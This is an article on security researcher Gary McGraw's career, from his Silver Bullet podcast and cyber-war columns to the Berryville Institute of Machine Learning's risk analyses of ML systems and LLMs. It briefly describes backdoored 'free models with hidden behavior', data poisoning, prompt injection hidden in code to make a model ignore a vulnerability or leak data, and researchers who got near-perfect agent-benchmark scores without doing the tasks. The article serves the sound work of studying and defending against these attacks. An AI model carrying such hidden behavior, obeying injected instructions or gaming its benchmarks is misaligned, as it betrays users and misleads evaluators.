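McGraw started the monthly *Silver Bullet Security Podcast* in April 2006. The name is a joke about "No Silver Bullet", an essay in which the computer scientist Fred Brooks argued that no single invention would make software much easier to build. Each episode was a conversation of about half an hour or less. The magazine IEEE Security & Privacy co-sponsored the series and printed excerpts, according to its *Silver Bullet Security Podcast*. McGraw writes in *Silver Bullet Security Podcast* that episodes averaged more than 13,000 listeners.

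The podcast's first run ended in December 2018 with episode 153. McGraw's CV mistakenly dates the last six episodes to 2019. TuneIn's page for *The Silver Bullet Security Podcast with Gary McGraw* lists them between July 30 and December 28, 2018, and one episode a month from April 2006 to December 2018 makes exactly 153. McGraw's website gives the right end date but says the run lasted thirteen and a half years, when it lasted twelve years and nine months.

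Many Silver Bullet guests had connections to McGraw's earlier work. Avi Rubin, who had studied the Diebold voting machine, was the first guest, and Ed Felten and Greg Hoglund appeared within the next sixteen months. Others, such as Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, the inventors of public-key cryptography, were more widely known. Howard Schmidt, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, appeared in 2012.

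Some guests came from companies that McGraw advised. Chess appeared in November 2006, and Fortify's whole technical advisory board, which McGraw chaired, followed two months later. Guests from Invincea, Dasient, Ntrepid and Black Duck appeared in years when McGraw sat on those companies' advisory boards. Software security was a small field and the guests were well informed, but the podcast also gave his business partners publicity.

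The podcast returned in March 2026 with episode 154. BIML now produced it, and it covered machine learning security. The episode's guest was Gadi Evron, who runs an AI security company. In the Silver Bullet Security Podcast transcript, McGraw compared many current tests of AI systems to a "badness-ometer", his old term for a tool that can show software is bad but can't show it's good. Evron thought measurement mattered, but he also thought security people had become too reluctant to frighten anyone, given how fast companies were adopting AI. Two months later, on the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *Silver Bullet Security Podcast 156* (2026), the veteran security executive Phil Venables discussed when a BSIMM for AI might appear.

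### Columns and the argument over cyber war

McGraw also wrote a regular column called "[In]security" for InformIT from 2008 to early 2012 and then for SearchSecurity until October 2015. He used it to introduce BSIMM, with a column on the framework in October 2008 and "Nine Things Everybody Does" in February 2009, a month before BSIMM's first edition. Another early column, "Top 11 Reasons Why Top 10 (or Top 25) Lists Don't Work", criticized the popular lists of common security mistakes. Later columns dealt with medical devices, mobile apps and government surveillance.

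His short articles for *Computer* covered similar topics. In 2018 he called software inventory "the new killer app for security". Only 57 of the 120 companies in BSIMM9 kept an inventory of the applications they were running, which helps explain his view.

When he co-wrote *Exploiting Software*, McGraw thought all developers should learn to attack programs. By 2010, conversations with Lipner had persuaded him to leave that training to security specialists and to teach developers to write code defensively. He also admitted that his books about attacks outsold those about defense by about four to one, which he compared to people watching motor racing for the crashes.

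McGraw's main public policy subject was "cyber war". In 2011 he and Nathaniel Fick wrote a chapter, "Separating the Threat from the Hype", for the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank. They argued that people were confusing war with espionage and crime, and that insecure software was a common cause of all three. McGraw also opposed "hacking back" at intruders and stockpiling cyberweapons, which he compared in talks and interviews to stones, a poor investment for a country that lives in a glass house.

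His best-known article on the subject, "Cyber War is Inevitable (Unless We Build Security In)", appeared in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2013. Its title sounds like the rhetoric he disliked. McGraw argues that the computers controlling power, water and other essential services are open to attack, and that cyber war is therefore inevitable unless designers make these systems secure.

Thomas Rid, a political scientist then at King's College London, had argued the opposite in the same journal a year earlier, in "Cyber War Will Not Take Place". Rid argued that an act of war has to be violent, political and a means to an end. He found no cyberattack that met all three conditions, and classed the known cases as sabotage, espionage or subversion. McGraw interviewed him for the podcast in November 2012.

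Rid has the stronger argument about the prediction. Weak software makes an attack possible, but a government still needs a reason to launch one, and fear of retaliation may hold it back. But McGraw's advice doesn't depend on the prediction, because secure software also keeps out spies and criminals, whose attacks nobody disputes.

### Boards and start-ups

McGraw's unpaid-looking roles were mostly in universities and professional bodies.

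He sat on the IEEE Computer Society's Board of Governors from 2006 to 2008 and has been on the dean's advisory council of Indiana University's computing school since 2005. He also advised the computer science department at the University of California, Davis, and the Information Security Institute at Johns Hopkins.

McGraw was a director of Cigital from 2004 and of Codiscope, a Boston company, from 2015. He also advised many security start-ups, often as chairman of the technical advisory board. Larger companies bought many of them, including Fortify (HP), Counterpane (British Telecom), Dasient (Twitter) and Invincea (Sophos). According to his CV, fourteen of the companies he directed or advised were acquired, four of them by Synopsys.

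Start-ups commonly pay their advisers in shares, so McGraw may have profited from some of these sales. As with Fortify, his advice also suited companies that sold what he recommended. Readers of his columns and surveys should know about this connection, though it doesn't make the advice wrong. He began giving that advice before most of these companies existed.

The pattern continued after he turned to machine learning. He chaired the technical advisory board of Protopia AI from 2022 to 2023 and that of CalypsoAI, which F5 later bought, from 2023 to 2024. In 2026 he joined the board of advisers at Starseer in Knoxville, Tennessee. Starseer's Tim Schulz was a guest on Silver Bullet that June. His other current business roles are at Vaultree, Maxmyinterest and Raven White.

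### Synopsys

Synopsys, best known for software used to design computer chips, bought Cigital and Codiscope in late 2016. Cigital had published the seventh edition of BSIMM under its own name that October. McGraw became vice president of security technology in Synopsys's Software Integrity Group, which sold tools and services for finding weaknesses in software, and chaired the company's technical advisory board. He kept working on BSIMM and the podcast, both of which now carried the Synopsys name.

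He left in the spring of 2019, after more than 23 years at Cigital and its new owner. The explanation at the time was retirement, but Daniel, in the March podcast *A Conversation with Software Security Pioneer Gary McGraw*, introduces him as recently "retired", in quotation marks.

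## The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, 2019–2026

McGraw started BIML with three associates in January 2019, according to The Parallax's *Freshly (un)retired, Gary McGraw takes on machine-learning security (Q&A)*. The nonprofit is named after Berryville, the small Virginia town where it is based, and the name is also a joking reference to the Santa Fe Institute, a well-known research center in New Mexico.

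The three associates were probably Harold Figueroa, Victor Shepardson and Richie Bonett, who co-wrote BIML's first article that August. Figueroa and Shepardson worked at Ntrepid, a company whose technical advisory board McGraw chaired, and Bonett was at the College of William & Mary. A later BIML press release, published in Journal of Cyber Policy as *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024), instead lists the founders as McGraw, Figueroa, Bonett and Katie McMahon, a former vice president of the music-recognition company Shazam. It is therefore safe to call Figueroa and Bonett co-founders. Shepardson, who worked on the early publications, isn't on the later list, and McMahon didn't co-write the 2019 article or the 2020 report.

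In *Interview with Gary McGraw* (McGraw and Farrow, 2024), McGraw recalls wondering in retirement what had changed in the 30 years since he had worked on neural networks. He and his colleagues began reading new research and decided that the people building deep networks were "completely clueless" about security. That was unfair to the many researchers who had already published attacks on these systems, and BIML's first article draws on their work. McGraw's more careful complaint, similar to one he had made about software in the 1990s, was that these researchers studied attacks on finished systems and ways to protect them, but paid too little attention to design.

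Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, recommended a $150,000 grant for research led by McGraw. The grant was to fund a taxonomy of known attacks on machine learning, work on a hypothesis about representation, and an architectural risk analysis of machine learning systems.

### Six kinds of attack

BIML had set itself the same three tasks in its first article. *Security Engineering for Machine Learning* (McGraw, Bonett and colleagues, 2019) divides attacks into manipulation, which changes how a system behaves, and extraction, which steals information from it. Either kind can target the system's input, its training data or the model itself.

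| Target | Manipulation | Extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Alter a stop sign so that a car reads it as a speed limit | Infer a patient's medical details from the dose a model recommends |
| Training data | Publish false data that a medical system will learn from | Recover details of the records a model learned from |
| Model | Release a free model with hidden behavior for others to adopt | Copy a company's private model |

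McGraw told The Parallax that BIML had thought of the hidden-behavior attack itself, but other researchers had demonstrated versions of it by 2017.

McGraw and colleagues hypothesized that systems would be more secure with better representations, meaning better ways of encoding what they learn. Engineers usually test a model on examples that resemble its training data, so a good score reveals little about unusual inputs, which an attacker is free to choose. A network may also include irrelevant noise in its representation of a turtle, so that slightly different noise makes it classify a turtle as a rifle. One proposed remedy was to discard irrelevant variation before it reaches the network. The hypothesis is plausible, and it fits McGraw's years of work on how a program represents the letter "b". But as of 2024, McGraw told Farrow, BIML still had nothing on the subject it was "willing to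 stand behind".

### The 78 risks of 2020

In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2020), McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues applied the design review that McGraw had developed for ordinary software to a generic machine learning system with nine components. They listed 78 risks by component and suggested remedies for some.

Google's translation system illustrates the nine components. The *raw data* include Wikipedia articles and news sites. *Dataset assembly* turns this text into matching pairs of sentences in two languages, and engineers divide the resulting *datasets* into parts for training and testing. The *learning algorithm* trains a neural network on the pairs, and *evaluation* scores its translations. Once the system is in use, a person's sentence is the *input*, the trained network is the *model*, Google Translate is the *inference algorithm* through which people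 use the model, and the translation is the *output*.

One of the thirteen risks under raw data is "looping". People put machine translations on the web, and Google later collects web pages to train the next version of its translation system. If some of those pages contain the system's own translations, it learns from its own mistakes as though a person had written them. The remedy is to look for such loops and avoid them, especially where both the training data and the system's output are public. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't explain how an engineer would recognize a machine translation among millions of pages. The evidence is also weak, since McGraw and colleagues call the Google story a rumor when they introduce the risk, then treat it as fact when they describe the remedy.

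Many of the risks don't require an attacker. In one example, a program that seemed to distinguish huskies from wolves was really detecting snow in the background. BIML counts failures like this as security risks because an unreliable system can't be secure. For the same reason, McGraw prefers "machine learning security" to the more common term "adversarial machine learning." The report's boldest claim is that data matter more to security than the learning algorithm does.

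BIML also picked the top ten risks, ranking adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) first and data poisoning second. Looping didn't make the list. The ranking is the judgment of four people who studied the design of a generic system. A design review can show that an attack is possible, but a company with a limited budget also needs to know how likely it is, and neither this report nor BIML's later one measures how often any of the risks occurs. Daryan Dehghanpisheh, president of the security company Protect AI, argued in Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024) that attackers usually had easier options, such as tricking a company's engineers.

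In *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modeling, called the report an important step but thought the long list might be hard to use. The entries overlap, and they mix things an attacker does, things that go wrong, and consequences. Shostack couldn't tell which problems belonged under "data confidentiality" and which under "storage", and insecure storage appears twice, once for raw data and once for datasets. He considered these problems fixable and suggested testing the document on its intended readers. The top ten is easier to use, and a Carnegie Mellon course has assigned McGraw's article about it.

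### The vendor's black box

By 2024 most companies that used machine learning no longer built their own systems. They rented a large language model (LLM) from a company such as OpenAI or Google and built products on it. BIML revised its analysis to account for this change, and on January 24, 2024, McGraw, Figueroa, McMahon and Bonett published *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models*, in which they identified 81 risks.

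The main change was that the vendor now controlled dataset assembly, the datasets, the learning algorithm and evaluation. These components were inside what BIML calls the black box, where only the vendor could see them. The vendor chose the training data, decided how to divide them and judged when the model was good enough. McGraw told Dennis Fisher on the Decipher podcast that customers therefore accept whatever decisions the vendor made about risk. BIML assigned 23 of the 81 risks to the black box and gave regulators a suggestion for each.

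Looping, renamed "recursive pollution", rose from outside the top ten to first place. LLM output can sound confident but be wrong, and people post it online, where vendors collect it to train the next model. McGraw compares the effect to the feedback when a guitarist stands too close to an amplifier. He also explains that a model learns common patterns best and tends to lose rare ones, such as the fine points on which medical experts disagree. A model trained on that output starts with less variety and loses more.

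McGraw said in 2024 that any collection of web data made after 2021 was "pretty suspect". That warning was too sweeping, because models have improved a great deal since then even though developers have used newer data and deliberately trained on text written by other models. Developers can filter that text and mix it with human writing, whereas the best-known experiments mostly trained each model on the output of the one before. The problem remains, though. In *From scaling laws to agentic grounding*, a survey of reliability risks, Ford (2026) warns that repeated training on model output can permanently reduce the variety in the data.

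### A list of ingredients

BIML wanted governments to regulate the companies that make LLMs before regulating the people who use them. In its 2024 report, BIML called it "folly" to control how people use the models without controlling their design. McGraw had spent decades persuading companies to improve security voluntarily, and he told Farrow that supporting regulation was "a little bit odd" for him.

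McGraw most wanted vendors to disclose what their models were trained on. He compared a model to a can of food, whose maker should have to list the ingredients, so that customers could ask why a vendor had included 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. In Decipher's *For AI Risk, 'The Real Answer Has to be Regulation'*, he asked vendors for a list of "exactly what crap it was that you ate."

An ingredients list would help buyers compare models and regulators investigate a suspected problem with a particular source. But it would leave out most of what happens in the black box, including how the vendor tested the model. McGraw also accepts that knowing the data wouldn't explain how a model works. He told TechTarget in *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models* that the risks exist in open and closed models alike.

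Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. This is similar to the list McGraw asked for, but much less detailed. *Fragile Foundations* (2025), a report from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, still described the models behind generative AI as largely unexamined and unregulated.

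### Data feudalism

McGraw extended the argument about data with Figueroa and Dan Geer, a veteran computer security researcher. Their Lawfare article, *Why the Data Ocean Is Being Sectioned Off* (McGraw, Geer and Figueroa, 2024), compares the early internet to unclaimed land. The first LLM companies collected whatever data they could reach. Once ChatGPT showed how valuable the data were, platforms such as X and Reddit restricted access and publishers such as the *New York Times* demanded payment, but the first companies kept what they had already collected. McGraw and his co-authors call this "data feudalism" because a few companies control the data, as lords controlled land, while the people who made it valuable by writing posts and articles have little say. A Tech Policy Press article later took up the term.

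They feared that newcomers would be unable to compete, since a model already cost about $100 million to train and access to the best data was being closed off. Free models that anyone can download have weakened that argument, because a company no longer needs its own vast store of data to build a product. The point about data is stronger, since most of these models come without their training data. The article praises OLMo, which released its data and tools as well, and suggests that smaller models trained on carefully chosen data would serve many users better. It mistakenly lists PaLM and Chinchilla, which are language models, as data sets.

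The Lawfare article argues that LLMs don't reason or understand, and that an LLM "can predict anything but knows nothing." McGraw objects even to the word "hallucinate", because it makes an ordinary error sound human. His caution about language is reasonable, but his description of an LLM to Farrow as a "bag of words" predictor has turned out to be a poor guide to what these systems can do. Two years later he attended a meeting about models that could find software weaknesses before the developers knew of them.

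### No security meter

BIML's *No Security Meter for AI*, published on May 13, 2026, argues that a company cannot make its AI secure by getting the best possible score on a security benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models. One reason it gives is that many of these benchmarks test the wrong thing.

One example is a benchmark from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, which tests whether a model can tell real vulnerabilities from code that only looks risky. It contains 14,822 pieces of code. Difficulty making this distinction caused the many false alarms in ITS4, and a model that could make it reliably would be a very useful code reviewer. But the benchmark doesn't measure how well the model resists attack. An attacker might still be able to hide an instruction in the code that made the model ignore a vulnerability or reveal private information.

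BIML also thinks benchmarks in general are poor measures of ability. Once a benchmark is public, its questions can end up in training data, and a model may then score well from memory. BIML cites researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who got near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents without completing any of the tasks. That is strong evidence that those eight tests were badly protected, but it doesn't make every benchmark score meaningless, because designers can fix the flaws. McGraw might criticize such fixes as "penetrate and patch."

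His deeper objection is that even a perfect test of one component couldn't establish security, which he thinks is a property of the whole system, as it is in ordinary software. A model that is harmless in a program that summarizes news could be dangerous in one that can read a company's email and send replies.

Benchmarks have a use that BIML's summary omits. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, most of whom work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed about 110 studies of benchmarks' shortcomings, yet describe benchmarks as fundamental tools for evaluating AI and note their growing role in regulation. A regulator needs some way to compare companies, and even a flawed test can show that a new version of a model is worse than the last.

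The case is stronger for adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Apostol Vassilev works on AI security at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In Goldman (2026), *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount*, a Fortune newsletter, he argues that no finite set of safeguards will stop every malicious prompt. Companies therefore have to keep attacking their own systems, fix what they find and prepare to recover from the attacks they miss. The aim is to make new attacks difficult and expensive.

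BIML compares the field's interest in red teaming and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) with software security in 1998, when people concentrated on penetration testing and buffer overflows. McGraw had been blunter in 2024, when he was angry that the White House had backed a public event for hackers to attack AI models. He told Farrow that you can't "pen test your way to security" and accused NIST of believing that a system was secure if it survived the known attacks. This misrepresented NIST, or at least Vassilev, who had told Dark Reading six weeks earlier that nearly all existing defenses were "limited and incomplete". Both men think a passed test proves little. They differ mainly on how to divide effort between testing and design, and a company needs some of each.

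### WHAT piles and good process

Instead of a meter, BIML recommends cleaning up "WHAT piles", McGraw's term for training data, and applying good assurance processes. In his usual explanation of machine learning, programmers who know how to do something write instructions for it, which he calls the HOW. If they don't know how, they can collect a huge number of examples of the result they want, such as pictures labeled "tiger", and train a machine on those examples, which he calls the WHAT.

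Cleaner data should help, because a model can't learn from a poisoned example that someone has removed. But the Lawfare article had called cleaning the data for a large model "perhaps ultimately undoable", and McGraw had asked Farrow what "clean" would even mean. Most companies can't clean their vendor's training data, only the data they add themselves, so this advice is mainly useful to the vendors and to companies that train smaller models.

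Since nobody can measure security directly, BIML would judge a company's process, as BSIMM does. An assessor would check whether the company reviews its designs, controls its data and tests its systems. BIML thinks this approach will "probably" work for AI, which is a reasonable level of confidence because BSIMM's own effectiveness is unproven. The report's executive summary doesn't mention regulation, which BIML had called the only answer two years earlier.

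An AI version of BSIMM would need enough companies with established programs to survey. When McGraw raised this on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast in May 2026, Phil Venables thought the field was close and that BIML might be a good place to do the work. McGraw answered, "Maybe." Venables said banks were the most advanced because they already had teams to check the mathematical models used for lending and trading, and that few other companies were as well organized. A survey started now would therefore mostly describe banks and technology companies, as BSIMM did at first.

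The security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted the executive summary in *On AI Security* (Schneier, 2026), adding only the comment "Good report". Purdue University scheduled McGraw to speak about the report on November 11, 2026, and the abstract for the talk repeats the summary unchanged.

### Claude Mythos and the wider dangers

McGraw has written much less about the broader dangers of AI than about its security, even though BIML's grant came through Open Philanthropy's team for potential risks from advanced AI. BIML's 2024 press release warned that generative AI threatened that year's elections by flooding the public with fakes. The Lawfare article adds that polluted models could damage the reliable information society needs, but leaves debate about other harms to others. McGraw told Dark Reading that BIML was "not anti-machine learning".

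He was also calm about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose skill at hacking caused alarm in April 2026. Goldman met him that month near Washington, where BIML had joined NIST, the software security group OWASP and other organizations to discuss standards for AI security. The meeting showed that these organizations take BIML seriously, but not that any of them has adopted its methods. McGraw warned that the stories companies like Anthropic and OpenAI tell can go beyond the facts, and recalled that nobody had needed to panic when software spread everywhere in the 1990s. In June he appeared in a segment on the German broadcaster DW News called "Is Claude Mythos Over?"

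His comparison with the 1990s is only partly reassuring, because attackers then had to do most of the work by hand and companies had years to learn from their mistakes. Rob van der Veer, who led the meeting, told Goldman that AI can now find weaknesses in AI systems quickly and in large numbers, often before the developers know about them.
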